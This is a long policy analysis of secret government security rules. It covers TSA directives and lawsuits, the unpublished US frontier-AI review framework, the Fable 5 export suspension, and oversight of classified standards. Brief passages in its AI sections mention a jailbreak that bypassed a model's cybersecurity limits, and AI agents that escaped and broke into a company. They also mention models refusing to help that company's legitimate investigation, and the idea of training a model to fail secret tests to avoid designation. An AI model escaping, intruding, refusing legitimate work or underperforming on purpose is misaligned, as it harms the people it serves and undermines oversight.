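A developer based in Paris would have a harder time getting American intelligence than the London laboratory. The United States can release intelligence to France, but the NSA would have to decide that doing so helped the United States. The agency might be slower to see a benefit in protecting a competitor of American companies, although it presumably would not want China to steal the French model either. France could also offer useful intelligence in exchange, which counts as a benefit under the American criteria.

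A warning about a French insider might be especially hard to share. American agencies generally need approval from the Director of National Intelligence to give a country intelligence about itself. If the thief's accomplice were a French official, that rule could cover the information the developer most needed.

European governments have their own intelligence services and can warn developers without American help. Britain said in April that it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but the work Reuters described was mainly testing models. A partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October goes further by providing for "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. France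 and Germany are not members of the Five Eyes.

### Whether allies may test American models

Allied governments also learn about threats by testing new models, but in 2026 it became less certain that American developers could let them. The U.S. framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

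In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request.

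The institute's director told Parliament that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. The Astra test could still fit the official's account if American testers had finished with the model before the British received it.

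On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treated this as a reversal of US policy. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan was confident that access to the models would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

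These events suggest that the administration wanted to see the models first rather than keep them from Britain altogether. They do not show what the framework requires, because officials could have made the September request without relying on it. They also give little evidence of how the administration would treat countries with less influence in Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a disputed claim that Anthropic provoked the June ban on foreign users by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. South Korea is also an American ally, but a developer with an office in Seoul cannot look up whether the framework treats South Korea like Britain.

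## Secret security directives in court

A company that objects to a secret security rule can ask a court to strike it down. Several American courts have heard such challenges to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security for airports, airlines, railways and pipelines. TSA has usually won. It lost a case about screening airport workers, but the judges left its rule in force.

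### What TSA can order

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it, a procedure known as notice and comment. Section 114(l)(2) of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets TSA skip this when its administrator decides that the agency must issue a regulation or security directive immediately to protect transport security.

Such a directive lasts no more than 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board's members come from seven parts of the executive branch, including the Pentagon and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022). Outside that branch, only Congress or a court hearing a lawsuit can check the directive.

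TSA's directives are also secret by default. The law lets TSA restrict information whose release would harm transport security, which TSA calls Sensitive Security Information (SSI). Its regulations treat every security directive as SSI, though the administrator can choose to publish one. SSI resembles the Safeguards Information that nuclear plants use, but the NRC publishes a general version of its rule, while TSA can withhold an entire directive from the public.

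### A passenger and an unpublished rule

John Gilmore, a Californian, sued over a TSA directive he had never seen. *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (Paez, 2006), a federal appeals court ruling, describes what happened to him.

On 4 July 2002 Gilmore tried to fly from Oakland to the Washington area and refused to show identification. When he asked who required it, one Southwest Airlines employee thought it was a federal aviation rule, another said it was a government law, and a supervisor called it airline policy. He tried United Airlines in San Francisco the same day. A ticket agent told him he could not fly without identification, but the head of ground security said he could if he went through a more thorough search. Gilmore refused to have his bag searched by hand, so United did not let him board.

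Another United security employee later told him that the rule came from government directives, which the employee could not show him. These directives differed between airports, reached the airline orally and changed as often as weekly.

Gilmore argued that the government had penalised him under a law it would not let him read. He also claimed that it had violated his rights to travel, to be free from unreasonable searches, to associate with others and to petition the government. In the trial court, the government would neither confirm nor deny that the directive existed, and the judge dismissed the case without reading the directive. The appeals judges ordered the government to hand it over, then read it in private, without Gilmore or his lawyers.

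They then rejected all his claims, including one about fair notice, the principle that people must have a reasonable chance to find out what the law requires. Paez reasoned that the main precedent Gilmore cited concerned a criminal law, whereas a passenger who ignored this directive only missed the flight. Gilmore also knew what he had to do, because he had learned it from airline staff and a sign at the ticket counter. On this view, a person can have fair notice of a rule without seeing its text.

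Gilmore also argued that a secret rule gave airline staff too much discretion. The judges read the directive and rejected this argument, finding that the directive "articulates clear standards". Gilmore's lawyers had never read it, so they could not contest that finding by pointing to ambiguous wording. The airline employees had disagreed about where the rule came from and whether a search was an alternative, which is some evidence that the rule was unclear to the people applying it. Paez did not discuss that evidence.

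The ruling is narrow. Gilmore could challenge only the identification rule, because that rule had kept him off the planes, so the judges did not consider the government's no-fly lists. They also did not decide whether the government could fine or imprison someone for breaking a secret rule. The airlines knew what the directive required of them, and a company that had to carry out a directive without reading it would have a much better case than Gilmore had.

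### The pipeline directives

In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused gasoline shortages. Until then, the government had relied on pipeline companies to follow its cybersecurity guidelines voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). That month, TSA issued a directive requiring the companies to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive, in July, required specific protections. TSA withheld the details as Sensitive Security Information (SSI), so companies could read the directive but could not freely show it to others who would have to help carry it out.

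Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) reported that the restrictions limited what companies could share with contractors and suppliers. Some requirements were also hard to meet with the computers built into pipeline equipment, many of which could not easily handle two-factor authentication. The manufacturer might know a workaround, but an operator would have to be careful about revealing the directive's contents to it.

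In a complaint to TSA that August, seven trade associations (AFPM, AGA, AOPL, API, APGA, INGAA, and GPA Midstream, 2021) argued that rigid measures and short deadlines could disrupt pipelines or make them less safe, and that TSA had left important technical questions unanswered. A company could propose an alternative measure, but it did not know how TSA would judge the proposal, how long that would take, or what it could do if TSA refused. The associations wanted notice and comment for future rules, but they accepted that TSA might need to keep some details secret and could consult companies in other ways.

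The associations also complained that the government had not shared the intelligence behind the directive with the companies it might affect. TSA's administrator had told a Senate committee in July that the directive was urgent partly because of additional threat information, but the government had offered a Secret-level briefing only to a limited group of associations in the Washington area. The associations asked for briefings for all the companies and for more unclassified information that staff without clearances could use.

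TSA received more than 380 requests for alternative measures, which suggests that the directive suited many pipelines badly. But TSA said that no company had reported an operational disruption due to the directive, so what the associations feared most had apparently not happened. In December 2021, TSA relaxed the deadlines for installing software updates.

The following July, TSA (2022) announced a revised directive built around "performance-based measures". It set four goals, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023). A pipeline had to be able to keep running safely if attackers got into the company's ordinary computer network. The company also had to control access to its critical systems, monitor them continuously and install security updates promptly. Each company chose its own methods and submitted a plan for TSA's approval.

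TSA published this version online, so anyone can now read what a pipeline company must achieve. The information that companies submit, including how each one meets the requirements, remains confidential.

The companies got these changes without a court ruling. TSA had also found that it could publish some directives safely, having released two less detailed ones for railways in December 2021. But publishing the requirement did not give companies the intelligence behind it. In September 2022 the Congressional Research Service still listed the quality, quantity and timeliness of the government's threat information as a concern.

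### Railways and airports

Federal appeals courts have since ruled on three more TSA measures:

| Measure | How TSA imposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for major freight railways | Emergency directives, which it renewed every year from 2022 | TSA won on 21 August 2025 |
| Physical screening of airport workers | A change to airports' security programmes, after consulting only the airports | TSA lost on 22 August 2025, but the rule stayed in force |
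| Cybersecurity for large airports | An emergency change to security programmes in March 2023 | TSA won on 20 January 2026 |

The freight railway CN argued that an emergency must be sudden, like a flood, so a persistent threat does not qualify. Two railway associations supported CN, arguing that TSA had used its emergency power for several years without showing that an emergency existed, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*.

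In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, Kirsch (2025) conceded that CN's argument had "intuitive appeal" but ruled for TSA. The law lets the administrator decide whether immediate action is necessary, and TSA had used recent intelligence to update each directive. Kirsch added that six national emergencies had already lasted more than 25 years. The judges saw no reason to distrust the government's reports about Russian and Chinese hackers.

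This decision gives TSA a reason to keep using directives. When TSA writes an ordinary regulation, it has to consider whether the costs are excessive for the security gained, but Kirsch held that this duty does not apply to directives. TSA had estimated that a permanent rule would cost freight railways about $100 million a year, much of which they were already paying under the directives. TSA did propose the permanent rule in November 2024 and take public comments, but it has also repeatedly renewed both sets of pipeline directives, according to a Federal Register notice.

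The court did not look closely at the oversight board's work either. The public record did not show that the board had ratified the May 2025 directive before its 90 days ran out on 1 August. The judges presumed it had, because neither side had said otherwise and earlier official notices had appeared months late.

TSA lost the case about airport workers, in which it had not claimed an emergency. In 2020 it proposed that large airports physically screen workers who enter secure areas, because it feared that insiders could help get weapons onto planes. It invited comments only from the airports and took nearly three years to finish the rule. TSA argued in court that its regulations allowed it to limit comments to the airports, and that public comments would have limited value because the rule mainly affected airports and TSA would probably withhold the details anyway.

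Srinivasan (2025), in *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, rejected both arguments. An agency cannot use its own regulations to escape a procedure that Congress requires, and the workers who would have to go through the screening might have had useful comments on it. The judges struck down the rule but, worried about security without it, delayed the effect of their decision until TSA could adopt a proper replacement or decide it no longer needed one. In the meantime, TSA had to report its progress every 60 days.

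The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* (2025) predicted that TSA would have to fundamentally change its approach, including how it balances secrecy and transparency. That seems too optimistic, because TSA still has its emergency power. Srinivasan also noted that TSA could sometimes skip public comment by showing "good cause", citing the same court's 2004 decision in *Jifry v. FAA*.

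A right to comment may not help much if the agency keeps the important details secret. The NRC agreed to a public rulemaking after Public Citizen sued over its 2003 orders, but most commenters saw only general phrases such as "suitable weapons". An appeals court upheld the resulting rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). TSA could similarly ask airport workers to comment on "appropriate screening" and put the actual procedure in a restricted document.

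Spokane's airport had a promising argument against TSA's cybersecurity measures but raised it too late. TSA first proposed the measures in August 2022, received hundreds of comments and withdrew the proposal. In March 2023 it imposed substantially the same measures on an emergency basis. The airport argued in court that they were invalid because the oversight board had never ratified them. But no one had raised this objection with TSA first, so Rao (2026), in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*, held that the court could not consider it. If the airport had objected in time, TSA could have asked the board to ratify the measures at a meeting that April.

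The airport also objected that TSA would collect many airports' cybersecurity details in one place, which could attract attackers. Rao accepted TSA's answer that it had measures to protect the data. A regulator that held the security plans of every frontier AI developer would face the same objection, and a foreign intelligence service would probably try much harder to steal those plans than the airports' details.

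### Evidence that only the judges see

The government submitted classified evidence about the threat in both cybersecurity cases. Both courts said they had relied only on public information, though Rao and her colleagues had also read the classified material. The railway and the airport could see and answer all the evidence the courts said they relied on. But a judge cannot entirely forget an alarming intelligence report, so the losing side must partly trust that the secret evidence made no difference.

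Gilmore was in a worse position, because the judges based part of their decision on the directive he could not read. They had little choice once he claimed that it was unclear. A court can often find public evidence that Russian hackers are dangerous, but it has to read a secret rule to judge whether the rule is clear.

### An AI developer's chances

Suppose Congress gives an AI security agency the same emergency power as TSA, with the same rules for lawsuits. The agency sends a developer a directive classified as Secret. It requires the developer to move its best model's weights, within 60 days, to machines that no more than 15 employees can access. The fine is $1 million for each day the developer is late. Four of the developer's employees have clearances, but none of its lawyers does.

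Under such a law, a developer would have a weak claim that the agency lacked authority to issue the directive. TSA had broad powers over transport security, and the judges interpreted them generously. The same directive issued today might have no statutory basis, and lack of authority would then probably be the developer's strongest claim.

A claim that the agency skipped public comment would also be weak at first, because a court would probably accept that the threat from foreign spies was an emergency. The claim would be stronger if the agency had not claimed an emergency and had spent three years negotiating the directive with developers alone, as TSA did with the airports. The developer's researchers could then argue that they should have had a say in who may work with the weights. But a court might leave the directive in force while the agency took public comment, in which case the developer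 would still have to move the weights.

The fair notice claim depends on who can read the directive. If the four cleared employees have the full text, a court would probably decide that the company knows what it must do, even if those employees struggle to explain it to their colleagues. If the agency fines the company for breaking a secret annex that nobody there has seen, the claim looks strong. Gilmore lost partly because staff had told him how to comply and he faced no penalty beyond missing his flights. A fine of $1 million a day is a much heavier penalty, though not a criminal one.

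The developer would struggle to win by arguing that the directive costs too much. In the transport cases, judges asked whether TSA had acted reasonably and explained its decision, not whether they would have made the same choice. A claim that the intelligence is wrong would be even weaker, because courts defer to the government on national security threats and the developer cannot see the reports.

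The developer might do better by showing that the agency misunderstood its systems. Suppose the directive assumes that engineers can reach the weights only through the main training cluster, when they can also reach them through the machines that test new models. Moving the weights as the agency ordered would then leave the second route open. The developer can prove this mistake from its own records, and an agency that ignored that evidence would have trouble showing that its decision was reasonable.

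However, the mistake might be in a classified explanation that only the judges can read, and they probably know little about training clusters and could easily miss it. The company would have to rely on law from outside these transport cases to argue that it has a right to see part of that explanation.

The developer's first problem would be that its lawyers cannot read the directive, yet under the rule that defeated Spokane's airport, it must raise every objection with the agency before it goes to court. The four cleared employees would have to spot the legal flaws themselves. A lawyer who applied for a clearance when the directive arrived would probably still be waiting when the 60 days ran out. The law excuses a company that had a "reasonable ground" for not raising an objection earlier, and lacking a cleared lawyer seems a good one, but getting a lawyer cleared in advance would be safer.

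### When the requirement is voluntary

A developer that receives only advice may have nothing to challenge in court. In Gilmore's case, the court could review the directive only if it was an "order", which has to impose an obligation, deny a right or fix a legal relationship. Paez decided that it was, because airlines had to obey it at once and Gilmore could not fly without complying. This requirement comes from a transport law, but a court would probably apply a similar test to other agencies' decisions.

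Officials might instead invite the developer to follow a classified list of security measures in return for regular threat briefings. If it agrees and later regrets the cost, a court may tell it that it is free to stop following the list. If it declines, it loses only the briefings, which, like the help offered under NSPM-11, it had no right to receive.

The harm may also be too uncertain for a court to consider. The developer might suspect that officials will hold its refusal against it when they award the next defence contract, but to sue, it must show an actual or imminent injury. The list could influence how developers protect their models for years without a court reviewing it.

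Even so, a developer may be able to sue once officials attach consequences to the list. If they barred the developer from releasing a model because it had ignored a listed measure, that decision would probably count as an order. The developer could then ask the judges to read the measure and decide whether officials had applied it fairly.

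## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing frontier models

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release. They finished the framework by 1 August and have apparently never published it. Developers are formally free to decline its terms. Between 2 June and 1 August, the government used a different power to cut off foreign access to two models that Anthropic had already released.

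### A classified test of what models can do

Under section 3 of the White House order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

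This is a secret test of models and sets no security baseline for developers. Suppose the NSA gives a model 100 programs with hidden flaws and counts how many it can break into. The NSA would learn from a score of 70 that the model is dangerous, but not whether the developer keeps the weights on a well-guarded server or lets 500 employees copy them. A developer with terrible security could escape designation because its model scored only 30. The government could use the scores to decide which models need the strongest protection, since models that are better at hacking are more valuable to steal, but section 3 does not link scores to protection.

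Under the voluntary framework in the rest of section 3, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is building would count as covered. It can then give them access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and help them choose those partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day review, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

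Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who receive it before the public. Press accounts often misdescribe the period as a review before public release. A developer that plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 May could give officials access from 1 April. But the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the banks may have the model before everyone else.

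Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Trump could hardly have created such a requirement this way anyway, because he cited no specific statute, and Just Security expects that the courts would quickly block a permit system without one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models without using the order. Anthropic received an export control directive on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive required the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States.

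American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The directive therefore reached Anthropic's foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it also covered citizens of allied countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

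Within hours of the Commerce order, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, five senators wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Commerce had not ordered the company to cut off Americans.

The directive contained no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak, which it considered narrow, had bypassed Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently tipped off the government. Anthropic said publicly that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, which must have made it hard to dispute that position or to know what fix officials would accept.

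On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the notice, under which "a license is no longer required" to export either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and most users had been without Fable 5 for about 19.

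Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The senators complained that the two sides had negotiated in private, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid the same treatment.

### How voluntary the review is

Lutnick's notice shows that the suspension worked as a licence requirement. Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing, but only under section 3, and Commerce relied on its separate export powers. A developer can therefore decline the review, release its model and lose the right to offer it to foreigners a few days later. Accepting the review would presumably not rule this out.

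The suspension showed that officials would act within hours and explain very little, and a developer is likely to remember that when they ask to see its next model. It is not evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing a review, because Anthropic could not have refused a classified test that officials had not yet built.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 may be better evidence of informal pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to the model after discussions with the administration, according to the U.S. Senate letter, which mentions no formal order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted rollout and an approved list of roughly 100 organisations with no published criteria. De Mooy thought the companies had probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI may also have had its own safety reasons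 for releasing the model slowly.

The threat of another suspension would not always persuade a developer to volunteer for review. If a developer thinks that skipping a 30-day review raises its chance of an 18-day suspension by 20 percentage points, it can expect to lose an average of 3.6 days by skipping. The review would be worth the delay only if a day of sudden shutdown did more than eight times as much harm as a day of planned waiting. It might, because customers would lose a tool they already relied on, and a licence requirement has no fixed end. The developer could also prepare for launch during the review, which would reduce the harm from waiting.

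Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists federal contracts, research funding and access to critical infrastructure programmes as other sources of government leverage. Anthropic had already faced some of this leverage in February, when the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge later concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center.

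Large developers may volunteer for the review because they feel pressured, because they see an advantage in it, or both. Just Security argues that the review lets them borrow the government's legitimacy and help decide who gets early access to the best models, which would strengthen their position against smaller competitors.

### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three unnamed people then said the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment.

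Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who spoke anonymously to the reporters behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026) or to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

| Reported term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks | Several unnamed people briefed on the meetings, in Axios |
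| It does not clearly define either term | The same report, and an unnamed source who spoke to Nolan |
| It excludes open-weight models | Unnamed sources in Axios and in Nolan |
| Developers should submit models close to public release, not early versions | Unnamed people familiar with the discussions, in Axios |
| Officials from several offices carry out the review | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Unnamed sources in Axios, which Nolan repeats |

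The framework probably excludes open-weight models, because two outlets each heard this from their own sources. The storage rule is less certain, because it comes from one outlet's sources, and some of them may have heard about the document without reading it.

Excluding open-weight models makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, because anyone can already download the weights, but much less sense as a way to find dangerous models, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them. As Nolan noted, the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry US officials most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies might not have volunteered for an NSA review anyway.

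### High-security storage for 30 days

If the sources are right about storage, the framework in effect contains a security requirement, even though the order sets no baseline. It is unclear who has to meet it. Trump made the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and other protections, which seem mainly to be a promise that officials will not leak a company's property. If so, the high-security environment might be the government's own.

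Nolan thought "employees" seemed to mean the developer's staff, who would then have limited use of their own model while officials tested it. That would be a considerable demand, but it would also address companies' internal use of powerful models before anyone outside has checked them, a problem earlier proposals had often missed.

Even on Nolan's reading, the protection would be brief. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model for 60 days before release and then sells access to it for a year. Thirty days of strict storage would cover about 7% of the time in which a thief could take the weights. A spy could also copy a slightly earlier version from the training cluster the week before the review began.

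No public account specifies which attackers the storage must withstand. "High-security" could mean RAND's SL3, meant to defend against criminals and insiders, or SL5, meant to defend against the most capable states. The two could cost a developer very different amounts.

### Who saw the draft

The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that the three companies wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House accepted this.

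In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a model to different groups and compares the results. A developer may run dozens of these tests, and treating every trial version as a new model could overwhelm the reviewers, so the change may be a sensible correction. But a developer might also describe a major upgrade as an A/B test, and outsiders cannot check whether the wording prevents that. Trump had told officials to design the framework with developers, so consulting them was not improper, but the officials chose which three would comment on the draft.

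Smaller and open-source developers have complained that the arrangement could push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. One source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room on 4 August. The White House official had said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the original three, but those companies may not all have seen the document. Developers of open-weight models also did not know whether they could submit a model. Their exclusion spares them a delay, but they may lose customers who want a reviewed product.

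*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Their argument is most convincing in the case of a small company about to train its first model with strong hacking abilities. That company has to decide whether to plan for a month's delay, while its larger competitors already know the terms. A company far below the threshold loses much less from the secrecy.

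### The reasons for secrecy

The administration has given very little public justification for withholding the framework. In the order, Trump classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and he did not require officials to publish it. When asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 29 September, when the White House unveiled its accord with the industry and another executive order, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That preference may partly explain why the framework is unpublished, since officials who see it as an arrangement between partners may not think the public needs to read it.

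The case for keeping the tests secret is much stronger. Campus Technology suggests that attackers could use published tests to evaluate or improve their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them and avoid designation.

These reasons for secrecy don't apply to who runs the review, how long it can last or how a company can object. De Mooy notes that the American government has for decades published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Secrecy also has limited value once staff at several companies know the terms. A capable foreign intelligence service could probably get them from one of those companies, while a small, law-abiding American developer could not.

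### The senators' nine questions

The five senators sent their letter on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, all Democrats, addressed it to six officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

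Several of their nine questions were based directly on the Fable 5 case. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company, formally or informally, to change a model under threat of export controls. An answer to that last question would make it much clearer how voluntary the review is.

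The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Some of their evidence is weak. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but share prices rise for many reasons. They also cited the company that OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. That example shows the harm of refusing legitimate requests, but it is relevant to government secrecy only if, as the senators suspected, developers had made their models more cautious because they did not know what officials would punish.

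A reply was due in early September. The administration appears not to have replied publicly, though it may have done so privately. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when one of the open questions Conner listed was who had access to it.

### The position in December

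Public commitments since then have mostly come through the accord. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed it. The companies, which had already promised auditors and board committees, agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". They might incidentally hinder spies, but the companies did not commit to any particular level of security for their model weights. Nothing reported from the meeting suggests that officials plan to publish the framework.

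Congress may force disclosure of the framework. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with the industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill that would move oversight to a civilian agency. From January, Democrats will also control the committees, which can subpoena the document rather than request it. A committee could still agree to read it in private, which would reveal the terms to a few dozen more people but not to smaller developers.

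## Checking a standard that the public cannot read

If a congressional committee obtains the unpublished AI framework in January, its members can judge terms that voters cannot see. Several other bodies already check secret security rules on the public's behalf. The value of such a check depends on what the reviewers see, how independent they are, whether they can force a change, and what they publish.

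### Committees and cleared auditors

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can read classified reports, and Congress can respond to what they find by cutting an agency's budget or changing the law. But the members have little time and small staffs, depend on the agency to give them the right documents, and can say very little in public about what they have read.

GAO works more slowly, and its cleared auditors may spend a year on one programme before writing a full report for Congress and other approved readers. The agency that owns the sensitive material marks what must be removed, and GAO publishes a shorter version, normally with a note that material has been omitted. An agency that GAO criticises therefore helps decide how much of the criticism the public can read.

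In October 2018, GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they had tested since 2012. A team of two needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take it over. GAO told readers how serious the problem was but did not name the weapons. In 2021, GAO found that the Pentagon was testing more thoroughly but that some contracts for new weapons still contained no cybersecurity requirements. GAO can only recommend changes, and an agency can satisfy it with fairly little effort, as the NRC did after GAO criticized the nuclear threat standard.

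*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 gives GAO no role and does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. This matters less than it seems, because a congressional committee can ask GAO to audit a programme even if the order doesn't provide for it. The NSA might resist, though, as one agency has already refused to show GAO the intelligence passages in NRC documents.

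Hickok also cited news that the administration had asked NIST's AI centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. An auditor could have compared those public assessments with the NSA's secret scores.

### The surveillance court's outside advisers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves spying on targets inside the United States and reviews the rules for some larger collection programmes. It normally hears only from the government. In 2015 Congress told it to keep a panel of cleared outside advisers, mostly lawyers. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or important legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. The government must also publish as much as it can of the court's significant opinions.

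In 2018, advisers helped the court examine how the FBI searched a large store of foreign intelligence for information about Americans. They argued that FBI staff should write down their reasons for such a search before reading the results. In October, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's procedures were inadequate. The following July, an appeals court upheld his ruling on record-keeping, and the FBI changed its procedures. The public could first read the opinions, with passages blacked out, in October 2019. In later opinions, the court found that FBI staff were still breaking the rules on searches.

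This is a stronger check than a GAO audit because the judges can refuse to approve a programme and the advisers are there to argue with the government. But the court learned about the FBI's improper searches mostly because the Justice Department reported them.

A similar adviser could help an AI developer whose lawyers have no clearances. In the invented case of the directive that overlooked a second route to the model's weights, a cleared engineer advising the judges might have spotted the mistake, though a cleared lawyer probably would not have.

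### Closed hearings at the NRC

The NRC's licensing boards can close a hearing when the evidence includes Safeguards Information and let vetted representatives of each side see the information they need. Opponents of a nuclear project do not always get such a hearing.

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a residents' group, opposed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The group wanted the NRC's environmental review to consider a terrorist attack on the site, and the NRC refused. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the agency could not simply exclude the subject. The NRC then studied the possibility of an attack and concluded that one would have no significant effect on the environment.

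The residents had forced the NRC to do the analysis, but much of its reasoning was secret, so they asked for a closed hearing where they could challenge it. The NRC refused again, and in 2011 the same court upheld the refusal.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain let the Chinese company Huawei supply its telephone networks on condition that British specialists could inspect the equipment. The evaluation centre for these inspections opened in 2010. Huawei paid for it and employed the staff, but the government granted their security clearances. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ oversaw the centre and published a report each year. Huawei had seats on the board, and an accountancy firm checked annually that Huawei was not directing the centre's work.

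In March 2019, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment. Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised in the previous year's report. The centre could not reliably confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. British officials blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

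Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements, but the board still gave only limited assurance in 2020. That July, the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which had cut Huawei off from chips that Britain trusted, so the board's reports were at most part of the case for removal.

The board published far more than the other bodies usually do, without printing Huawei's code or giving attackers a list of flaws. Anyone could read that the company's engineering was bad and was not improving.

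| Reviewer | What it sees | Independence | Power to force a change | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
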